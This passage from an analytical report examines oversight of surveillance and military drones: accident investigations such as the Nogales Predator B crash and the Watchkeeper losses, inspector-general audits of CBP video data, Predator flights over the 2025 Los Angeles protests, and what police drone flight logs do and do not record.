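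According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the lack of an instructor in the control station. The border agency had approved him to fly the Predator B only if an instructor was present. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no such fuel lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. The instructor was in a building across the airfield's parking area, and the pilot called him by mobile phone during the emergency.

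This was a failure of authorisation, because nobody enforced the sensible condition the agency had attached to its approval. Nothing in the control station linked the instructor's presence to the launch, whereas in the Petri net models described earlier, a rule could have blocked the launch until someone recorded that he was in the room.

Maintenance oversight was weak as well. The console had frozen nine times in the three months before the crash, including twice before take-off on the day of the crash. Staff usually restarted the system and carried on. Before the flight, they swapped the main circuit boards between the two consoles, which may have moved the fault to the backup. The border agency had delegated maintenance to General Atomics, and the agency's supervisors lacked the engineering expertise to check the work.

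The Federal Aviation Administration has limited authority over aircraft on government work, so the border agency had to regulate the flights it was running. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted experts to oversee the contractor's maintenance, a backup pilot or equivalent for every flight, clearer fault warnings, and a design that prevented accidental engine shutdowns. By October 2007 the border agency had reviewed its programme and introduced stronger controls, but neither it nor General Atomics had released the details that the NTSB needed to assess a proposed change to the consoles.

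### Who knew where the drone was?

When the engine stopped, the Predator switched to battery power and turned off some equipment to save electricity, including its satellite link and its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control. The pilot then sent the drone into its lost-link routine. It began to follow the pre-set route, but without an engine it kept descending until the ground station could no longer reach it.

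Controllers had reserved the airspace between 14,000 and 16,000 feet for the flight. The drone fell below 14,000 feet, where other aircraft had no warning of it. The controllers contacted the pilot after they lost the drone's signal, but he did not tell them about the descent. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency, which would have alerted other controllers and pilots. The agency also made no early contact with a military radar unit that might have been able to measure the drone's height without a transponder.

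Notification had also failed before the flight. The border agency was supposed to share its lost-link routes with the FAA and air traffic control, but it later changed some without telling the controllers. A contractor had designed the routes, and the agency had accepted them as proposed. The NTSB found no standard method for keeping the routes away from towns and other places where a crash could do harm. If the link did not return, the drone would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route.

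Pilots did not fully understand the routes either. One entered a lost-link height at take-off but did not raise it when the drone moved to an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed there, the drone could have descended out of its reserved airspace by itself. The table for the village road lists approval of the pre-set instructions as the last human control over a drone that loses its link. At Nogales, someone had approved the instructions, but the crew did not know exactly what the drone would do and the controllers did not have the latest version.

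The NTSB recommended lost-link routes that end in a safe crash zone, training on those routes, and regular meetings between drone pilots and local controllers. It also wanted the agency to record telephone calls. Controllers had recorded the early radio calls, but once the search for the drone began, the pilot spoke to controllers and support staff by phone, so investigators could not check what each side had said.

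### Two accidents in 2025

Recent British reports describe similar problems in newer aircraft. In December 2025 an experimental fixed-wing drone left its approved area over Salisbury Plain during a test flight, according to *Experimental Drone Variant 4J*, a report by Britain's civil aviation accident investigator, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). A fault in the navigation module caused the drone to breach its geofence, a boundary set in software. A geofence depends on the drone's estimate of its own position, so a navigation fault can take the drone across the boundary without anyone ordering it to cross.

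The operators had lost command and control, and the flight ended only after someone confirmed that the drone was over a safe area. This was better than cutting the engine of WK050 over the end of a runway. The operator has since added a way to switch to other sources of position data and a clear alert for the pilot when that data is faulty.

In March 2025 a Tekever AR3, a smaller drone from the company that makes Watchkeeper's replacement, suddenly pitched down and crashed at Aberporth during a training flight. Tekever's safety department thought a motor moving one of the control surfaces had probably failed, but the AAIB notes that the drone recorded the commands sent to these motors and not the positions they reached.

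Surveillance records can have the same weakness. A log may contain the command "stop following" without showing whether the camera turned away. To check when a pursuit ended, an auditor would need both the command and either the camera's actual direction or the video.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the automation did | Authorisation | Notification | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WK006, 2015 | Registered a landing in mid-air | Valid, but the officer could not properly assess the crew's final plan | Investigators arrived the same day; the report became public about 13 months later | Failed: the software could still register false landings a year after a similar crash |
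| WK050, 2018 | Missed a real landing, then tried to go around | No failure reported | The report became public 13 months later, after a request | The pilot could intervene, but doing so caused the crash |
| Nogales, 2006 | Shut off the fuel when control moved to the other console | Failed: the pilot flew without the required instructor | Failed: controllers lacked the current lost-link routes and did not hear from the pilot that the drone had left its airspace | Failed: the agency could not properly check its contractor |
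| Salisbury Plain, 2025 | Left its area because of a navigation fault | No failure reported | The pilot had no clear alert about faulty position data | Partly worked: the flight ended over a safe area |

Many of the rules described earlier treat the ability to stop a system as a main form of human control. In the Nogales and WK050 accidents, stopping the engine destroyed the aircraft. A supervisor who thinks that a surveillance drone is following the wrong man should therefore be able to turn the camera away or end the pursuit while the drone keeps flying. Separate controls for these functions would also let a junior officer end a pursuit without risking a crash.

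The cases also suggest that the conditions on an approval need as much attention as the approval itself. In the WK006 case, the authorising officer had no headset, and in the Predator case, the instructor was in another building. A record showing only that each flight had approval would not have revealed either problem. A better record would include where the approver was, what information they had and whether the crew had met the conditions.

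### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports cannot show how often a practice leads to harm. Crews had selected Master Override before two of the Watchkeeper crashes. If crews had used it for 20 landings, 10% of those landings ended in a crash, but if they had used it for 2,000, only 0.1% did. The crash reports alone cannot show which is correct. Calculating an accident rate from the loss of five aircraft out of 54 would also require the number of flights or flight hours.

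Near misses receive less attention than accidents. The Defence Accident Investigation Branch can investigate them, but the British armed forces hold full service inquiries only after death, serious injury, major damage or environmental harm. Other investigations are discretionary. In the year to March 2024, the Defence Safety Authority opened four service inquiries and four discretionary investigations across all of British defence, not just drones.

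A near miss can reveal a problem just as well as a crash. In July 2004 the US Coast Guard was flying an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, when the crew accidentally shut off the fuel while switching consoles. They restarted the engine, but less than two years later the same kind of mistake caused the crash near Nogales. A report on the earlier incident might have led to a safer console, although the border agency would still have had to read and act on it.

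Flights on which oversight worked seldom produce a report. If an authorising officer refuses to approve a flight because of fog, or a captain decides to wait an hour before landing, investigators have nothing to examine. If WK006 had landed safely on its third attempt, the crew might have remembered Master Override as the setting that saved the drone. Researchers would need to study ordinary flights to find out how often supervisors prevent accidents and how often they are lucky.

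Investigators also depend on the organisations they examine. The WK006 panel could read the specification for the landing software only under the supervision of two companies involved in making the drone. The border agency classed its entire flight permission from the FAA as sensitive, so the NTSB could discuss some safety problems only in general terms. Outsiders cannot fully check the findings because of such limits, though this does not make the findings wrong.

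British safety investigations do not assign blame. This encourages witnesses to be frank, which is valuable when a crew has made an embarrassing mistake. In Verdiesen's framework, however, the forum that holds an actor to account can also impose consequences, so an inquiry provides only part of that accountability. A court or disciplinary body would have to impose any consequences separately.

The biggest gap for surveillance is the narrow definition of an incident. The Defence Safety Authority's WK043 report limits the term to events that damage an aircraft, injure someone or compromise air safety. This excludes a flight in which a drone follows the wrong person home and lands safely. The aircraft may also work perfectly before a mistaken strike, such as those in Uruzgan and Kabul, when people misinterpret what they see. Armed forces and police could close part of this gap by requiring crews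 to report any pursuit that began without approval or followed the wrong person, even if nobody complained and the drone came back undamaged.

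## Audits and records of drones in use

Most surveillance flights end without a crash, so accident investigators never look at them. Outsiders learn about these flights mainly from inspectors' reports and published flight logs, and sometimes from hobbyists who listen to air traffic control.

### Military flights for civil authorities

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has an inspector general who audits it independently of its managers. The DoD Inspector General (2015) examined how the armed forces had used drones to help civil authorities at home since September 2006, when the Pentagon issued interim rules for such flights. Those rules required the Secretary of Defense to approve each use, and no secretary had delegated that power.

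The inspectors asked the services and the National Guard Bureau for every case, including refused requests, with documents showing how each was approved. They received a list of fewer than 20 cases. Staff had handled each request differently. Many went through the channels for training exercises and a few through the services' own channels. Interviewees said the secretary, his staff and the civil authorities had settled others by telephone. The inspectors found no document that described the whole approval process, but they concluded that the department was "fully compliant" with law and policy.

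The two findings do not contradict each other, because a flight can be lawful even if its paperwork is poor. However, the inspectors relied on cases that the services reported themselves, along with interviews and spot checks. A unit that had flown without seeking approval would have had to report itself. Where officials gave approval by telephone, the inspectors may have had little evidence besides people's memories.

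The services also disagreed about what the rule meant. An Army manual said that the secretary must approve all requests, while an Air Force instruction said that certain flights "may" need his approval. An Air Force drone took part, without the secretary's approval, in an exercise with the Department of Energy that simulated a leak of hazardous material. The Joint Staff had decided that approval was unnecessary because the drone stayed in military airspace. Another unit wanted to train with the same department during the fire season but gave up because getting the secretary's approval seemed too burdensome. When a mayor asked a Marine Corps unit to look for potholes, its commanders decided that it made no sense to ask the secretary.

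These cases offer some evidence on whether senior or junior officers should approve surveillance. Requiring senior approval clearly prevented flights, including one that was plainly not urgent. But it also discouraged useful training, partly because commanders did not understand when they needed approval.

The inspectors recommended a standard approval process. The Pentagon responded by pointing to a memorandum of 17 February 2015, which required governors to apply in writing and units to give at least 30 days' notice of certain training flights. It also barred surveillance of "U.S. persons" unless the law permitted it and the secretary approved. For coordinated search and rescue, certain commanders could approve a flight and inform the secretary promptly afterwards. In a report dated 20 March, the inspectors accepted the memorandum as an adequate response. The rules were only a month old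 by then, so there was little evidence of whether units followed them.

### Who looked after the border agency's video?

Auditors have far more drone flights to examine at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) than at the FBI. The FBI had used its own drones in just 13 investigations by August 2014, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2015). CBP's Predators flew 635 missions, totalling 5,625 flight hours, in fiscal year 2017, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP Has Not Ensured Safeguards for Data Collected Using Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), which examined what happened to the pictures the drones took.

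The drones sent their video and radar data to a group of eight connected programs and subsystems, where CBP could keep recordings for up to five years. Department policy required a short privacy analysis before anyone used such a system, but nobody had done one. CBP's privacy office did not know the system existed until the auditors asked about it in October 2017. CBP had also been operating the system for more than two years without the formal security approval that every sensitive system needed.

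CBP officials argued that the system held no personal data. This was plausible because the drones had to stay at or above 19,000 feet, and a picture from that height may not identify anyone. The privacy office later agreed that the system contained no personally identifiable information but still classed it as privacy-sensitive, because the video could reveal a person's presence and become part of an investigation.

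The audit also shows that a log can provide little oversight. The system recorded all access and activity, but staff did not check the records regularly. The auditors found in them that employees had connected 24 devices to the workstations, including memory sticks, external hard drives and mobile phones. Only two were on the list of authorised devices. The officer responsible for security first suggested that drone operators might have used the others to transfer data. He later said he could not confirm this because he could not establish when the devices had been connected, and by then nobody could determine whether any video had left the building.

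CBP agreed to all ten of the auditors' recommendations. It had completed one by the time the report appeared, and the auditors considered the plans for the other nine acceptable. The audit describes the system in 2017 and 2018, so it does not show how well CBP protects its video now.

Other audits found weaknesses in the flight records. According to GAO's *Border Security* (2017), CBP had not updated its written guidance on recording Predator missions since 2014, and its bases recorded mission data inconsistently. An earlier GAO analysis found that more than 80% of the agency's drone flight hours were in border and coastal areas. The department's own review had not examined where the drones flew, so Congress could not have learned from it how much flying took place elsewhere.

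A more recent inspector general's report found that the Border Patrol's small drones lowered costs and got information to agents more quickly, but also found technical failures, maintenance problems and an ageing fleet, according to Defense Daily's *Small Drones Improve Border Patrol's Operations But Limitations Exist, DHS IG Says*. These findings can help managers decide which drones to buy, but they do not show who approved a flight.

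### Predators over Los Angeles

In June 2025, CBP flew Predators over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The public learned of the flights in stages, mostly from people outside the government:

| Date in 2025 | What became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Aircraft without call signs were circling the protests | Hobbyists who track flights |
| 10 June | Air traffic control recordings indicated that two of them were Predators | 404 Media, a technology news site |
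| 11 June | The drones were supporting Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | CBP, after the news reports |
| Later | The Predators flew for at least four more days | Flight trackers |

A call sign identifies an aircraft to controllers and to anyone else following the flight. 404 Media's *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles* explains that without one, it was harder to tell what type of aircraft was over the city and which agency was flying it. Hobbyists worked out both by listening to controllers talk to the pilots, and 404 Media's *DHS Flew Predator Drones Over LA Protests, Audio Shows* describes how reporters checked the recordings against flight data. CBP then confirmed the flights within a day, but it might not have announced them if nobody had been listening.

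DHS said that the flights supported federal officers and denied that it was watching activity protected by the First Amendment, such as speech and assembly. On 31 July five senators asked which officials had requested the Predators, when, and who had approved them. They wrote that the department had not explained specifically who made the request or why it was necessary (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). CREW (2025), a government watchdog group, sought records under the Freedom of Information Act.

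palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance* adds that DHS did not directly answer questions about the later flights. Officials told its reporter that the government had previously avoided flying Predators over demonstrations so that people would not think it was spying on them. The last such flight they knew of was over Minneapolis in 2020.

None of this shows that the flights broke a rule. A senior official may have approved them all for a good reason, such as warning officers about burning vehicles. CBP's 2013 privacy assessment describes a standard process for handling other agencies' requests, in which staff consider both agencies' legal powers. If staff followed that process in June, the department should have documents that answer most of the senators' questions. Protecting officers could justify secrecy during the flights, but it is a much weaker reason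 for not naming the approving office seven weeks later.

On 10 June, before the public knew who had sent the drones, the department posted drone video of the protests online. The video showed people in the crowd and had a dramatic soundtrack and a caption about "LA rioters". The senators thought this seemed to breach the 2013 assessment, which restricts drone video to authorised staff who need it. palabra notes that it was unclear whether the video came from a Predator.

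CBP flew drones in support of ICE at least 50 times between March 2024 and March 2025, according to a log described in 404 Media's *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year*. It also flew them for the FBI and other agencies. The log, which 404 Media obtained through a public records request, ends before the Los Angeles protests.

### Police drones at protests

The Los Angeles police publish much more about their drones than the border agency does. Software engineer John Wiseman used their flight data to count at least 31 launches over a protest on 31 January 2026 and 32 over another on 28 March, according to The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026). Police had introduced the programme to send drones ahead of officers to emergency calls.

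The data includes take-off times, so outsiders could compare the flights with other events. On 28 March the drones began circling at 2 p.m. Police ordered the crowd to disperse at 5:30 p.m., and nine of the 32 flights had started by then. Police arrested 75 people, 74 of them only for failing to disperse.

A police lieutenant told The Intercept that the incident commander requests drones at protests, and that "99 percent of the time" this is because the commander has reported a crime in progress. He said police sometimes just want to see how big a crowd is. He declined to discuss any single flight when asked about flights made before the dispersal order. According to LAist, a department representative later told the city's police commissioners that one flight on 28 March was a response to a report of someone possibly throwing objects. Outsiders would need a reason like that for each of the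 other 31 flights to test the 99% claim.

The department's policy forbids officers from recording lawful protesters to identify them, and the lieutenant said that police record only when a crime is occurring. This protects the crowd, but the pilot and officers on the ground can still see the live picture, and most of the evidence of what they watched disappears as soon as they have watched it. If the drone logged its camera's direction and zoom, an auditor could check where the camera pointed without seeing anyone's face.

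Texas state police also flew drones over "No Kings" protests and released a spreadsheet of the flights. DroneLife reported in 2025 that the reason given for most of them was "Providing Security at a Large Public Event". That reason would fit any flight over any protest, so it does not explain why police sent a drone to a particular one. The agency promised not to use the images to identify or investigate anyone.

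### What a flight log contains

Hundreds of American police and public safety agencies now publish flight logs. The data analysis firm AH Datalytics had gathered 294,652 flights by 182 agencies in 32 states in its *Law Enforcement Drone Flight Log* (2026) by 3 September 2026. The firm calls every count a minimum because agencies choose which flights to publish. It explains in *About the data* that two of the five agencies using one vendor's portal show only the last 30 or 60 days, so its copy now includes flights that the public can no longer find on the original site.

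The logs vary widely in how often they link flights to other records. Los Angeles gives a case number for 99.8% of its 9,810 flights, according to AH Datalytics' *Los Angeles Police Department, CA*. Fairfax County, Virginia, gives none for the 38 flights in AH Datalytics' *Fairfax County Police Department, VA*. An auditor can use a case number to find the file that should justify the flight, though the number alone does not justify it.

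The San Francisco Police Department's log covers its whole drone fleet. By the end of June 2026 it listed 7,481 flights, 5,431 of them with a description of the event, according to AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA*. The other 2,050 flights, or 27%, had no description.

The San Francisco Police Department has also changed how it records the purpose of each drone flight. Until September 2025, officers described the purpose in their own words. To collect data more consistently, the department now has them choose from a short list, which it gives as criminal investigation, training or test, major or critical incident, and fire or mutual aid. The fixed list makes flights easier to count, but "criminal investigation" does not distinguish a search for a murderer from a search for a stolen bicycle.

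This loss of detail came just as flights rose sharply. Police flew drones 1,371 times between May 2024 and the end of August 2025, most often to pursue suspects in car thefts, robberies or burglaries, according to a San Francisco Chronicle analysis that Government Technology republished. If the two counts are comparable, about 6,110 flights followed in the next ten months, or 611 a month. Melendez and Myers (2026), in *A look at SFPD's new drone program*, likewise found more than 600 a month. More than four-fifths of the flights in the log therefore date from after the change.

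San Francisco publishes the date of each flight but not the time, so nobody could use its log to show, as Wiseman did in Los Angeles, that drones were above a protest before police ordered the crowd to leave.

Individual entries can be hard to interpret even when every field is full. The table shows four from the Hayward Police Department's *Flight Logs* (2026), from a city across the bay, and one from San Francisco:

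| Entry | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|
| Hayward, 5 February: 20 minutes, "Search Warrant", with a case number from 2020 | Whether a judge approved the drone or police used it while searching a building under a warrant, and whether the case is six years old or someone mistyped the number |
| Hayward, 9 February: 72 minutes, "Public safety and life preservation missions" | Who was in danger, and from what |
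| Hayward, 27 February: 12 minutes at another address, "Search Warrant", with the same case number as on 9 February | Whether the first incident led to the warrant or someone reused the number by mistake |
| Hayward, 31 March: 22 minutes, "Drone as a First Responder" | What the call was about, since this is the name of a programme |
| San Francisco, 29 June: 10 minutes, "Criminal Investigation", described as "MISC" | Which offence police were investigating |

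An auditor with access to the case files could probably settle most of these questions in an afternoon, but a resident reading the log cannot. Logs filled in by hand are also likely to contain some errors. The Chula Vista Police Department, the California force that pioneered sending drones to emergency calls, acknowledges in *Drone Program* that its databases partly depend on manual entry and may at times differ from the actual flight data.

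Neither Hayward's log nor San Francisco's has a column for when a drone began to follow someone. This omission will matter more as the software improves. In 2025 the head of Skydio, which makes the Los Angeles drones, demonstrated how two officers could fly eight drones between them while software followed people of interest automatically. If all eight drones followed someone for ten minutes, a log like Hayward's would gain eight rows, each with a duration and perhaps the words "Public Safety".

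### Recorded approval and considered approval

Even if every log named the person who approved each flight, the name would not show whether that person approved out of habit, like the team leader in the earlier example of 100 tracking requests.

Published logs that list only flights omit refused requests, so they cannot show whether the approver reads the requests. A sergeant who reads every request in a month, approves 100 and refuses 30 would have the same log as one who approves 100 without reading any. The Pentagon's inspectors asked for refused requests as well, but with fewer than 20 cases they could not calculate a useful refusal rate.

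Publishing refusals would help but would not be enough, because a sergeant who refuses nothing may be careless, or may work with officers who ask only when they have good reason. The time between request and approval is another clue. Someone who approves a three-paragraph request after two seconds did not read it, but a two-minute delay doesn't show that they did, since they might have been doing something else.

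A better test is for an independent reviewer to take a random sample of requests and decide each one from the information available to the approver at the time, without knowing the original decision. By the 3/n rule used earlier for test flights, a reviewer who found no unjustified flights in a random sample of 60 could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 5%. Los Angeles would have to open only 60 of its almost 10,000 files. This works only if each file preserves the original request and the information behind it, not just the word "MISC".

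In some programmes, an audit may have no separate approver to check. Chula Vista's drone pilots can listen to emergency calls live and launch in response, and the drone sometimes reaches the scene before officers on the ground know about the incident. The pilot who decides to launch is a trained incident manager, but is also the person who wants the drone's view of the scene.

Requiring a second person's approval before launch would reduce some of the drones' benefit. In one case, a Chula Vista drone zoomed in on a man reported to have a gun and showed that he was holding a cigarette lighter, according to inewsource (2026). Officers who learn that before they arrive are less likely to shoot him. For flights like this, it makes more sense to let the pilot launch at once and have someone else review a sample of flights later. A second person could still decide whether the drone may follow someone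 away from the scene, since the police would have footage to judge from by then.

### How much should be public?

Arguments about secrecy are most developed for armed drones. In *Military drones in Europe*, Dorsey and Amaral (2021) argue for more openness about large armed drones, especially when states use them for targeted killings outside recognised war zones. They accept that governments must sometimes withhold operational details, but argue that national security does not justify hiding the general legal and policy framework, such as who may approve a strike and under what conditions.

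A study published by Chatham House considers the timing of disclosure. Some military analysts hold that the need to protect an operation limits what can be disclosed beforehand but may not prevent relevant information from being released afterwards. The study calls this distinction intriguing and leaves it to future research.

The distinction is less clear for surveillance, because a strike is over in seconds while a drone may watch the same road every night for months. Smugglers could use a published log of Monday's flight to work out where the drone will be on Tuesday. Details of what the operators saw could also reveal how well the camera works in fog or through trees. An army therefore has good reason to wait longer before publishing a surveillance log than a strike report, and perhaps to publish only totals. It has much less reason to hide the rank of the officer who must approve following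 a person, since knowing the rank would help smugglers little.

Dorsey and Amaral also argue that openness can benefit the armed forces themselves, because publishing accurate information promptly can counter false stories, build trust between allies and help commanders learn which tactics work. In a small example of the opposite, the Pentagon's inspectors cleared the department of misusing drones in the United States in a 2015 evaluation, but marked that conclusion "For Official Use Only". It became public about a year later, after a records request by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who called the marking odd (Aftergood 2016).

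People do not always believe published figures. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported that air strikes by the Royal Air Force between 2014 and 2019 had killed or injured 4,315 Islamic State fighters and killed one civilian. Dorsey and Amaral write that this "challenged credulity", and critics took it as a sign of inadequate investigation. Outside groups can compare such figures with local news reports and witnesses' accounts, though war zones are hard to reach. Surveillance is harder for them to check, because people in a village usually know when a bomb has fallen on it but may never know that a drone filmed them or that an analysts' cell marked one of them as a fighter.

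An error of that kind is sometimes discovered only after a strike. In Uruzgan in 2010, a Predator crew mistook travelling civilians for insurgents and called in helicopters, which killed between 16 and 23 people and injured another 12. If the helicopters had not attacked, the wrong label might have stayed in the files. For wartime surveillance, the most realistic check is probably to have an inspector with security clearance compare a sample of labels with the video.

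Disclosure can also harm the people whom oversight is meant to protect. Chula Vista publishes records of its drone flights but resists releasing the video. Some of that video presumably shows people in distress, and publishing it would expose them to the public as well as the police. The Homeland Security video of the protests shows how an agency can release footage for its own purposes while saying little about who approved the flights. It would be better for agencies to publish the approvals and refusals and show the video only to a reviewer who must keep it confidential.

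Whoever reviews the video should also check who received it. Dorsey and Amaral warn that some European activities may contribute to American strikes that could be unlawful. For three years from 2017, Chula Vista's police unwittingly gave immigration agencies access to data from their licence plate readers. Before CBP gives drone recordings to other agencies, it removes the coordinates, the camera's location and the date and time. This conceals how the drones operate, but recipients cannot tell from the file when or where CBP made the recording. CBP would need to keep the original details with a record of each recipient so that an investigator could trace the video back to the flight.
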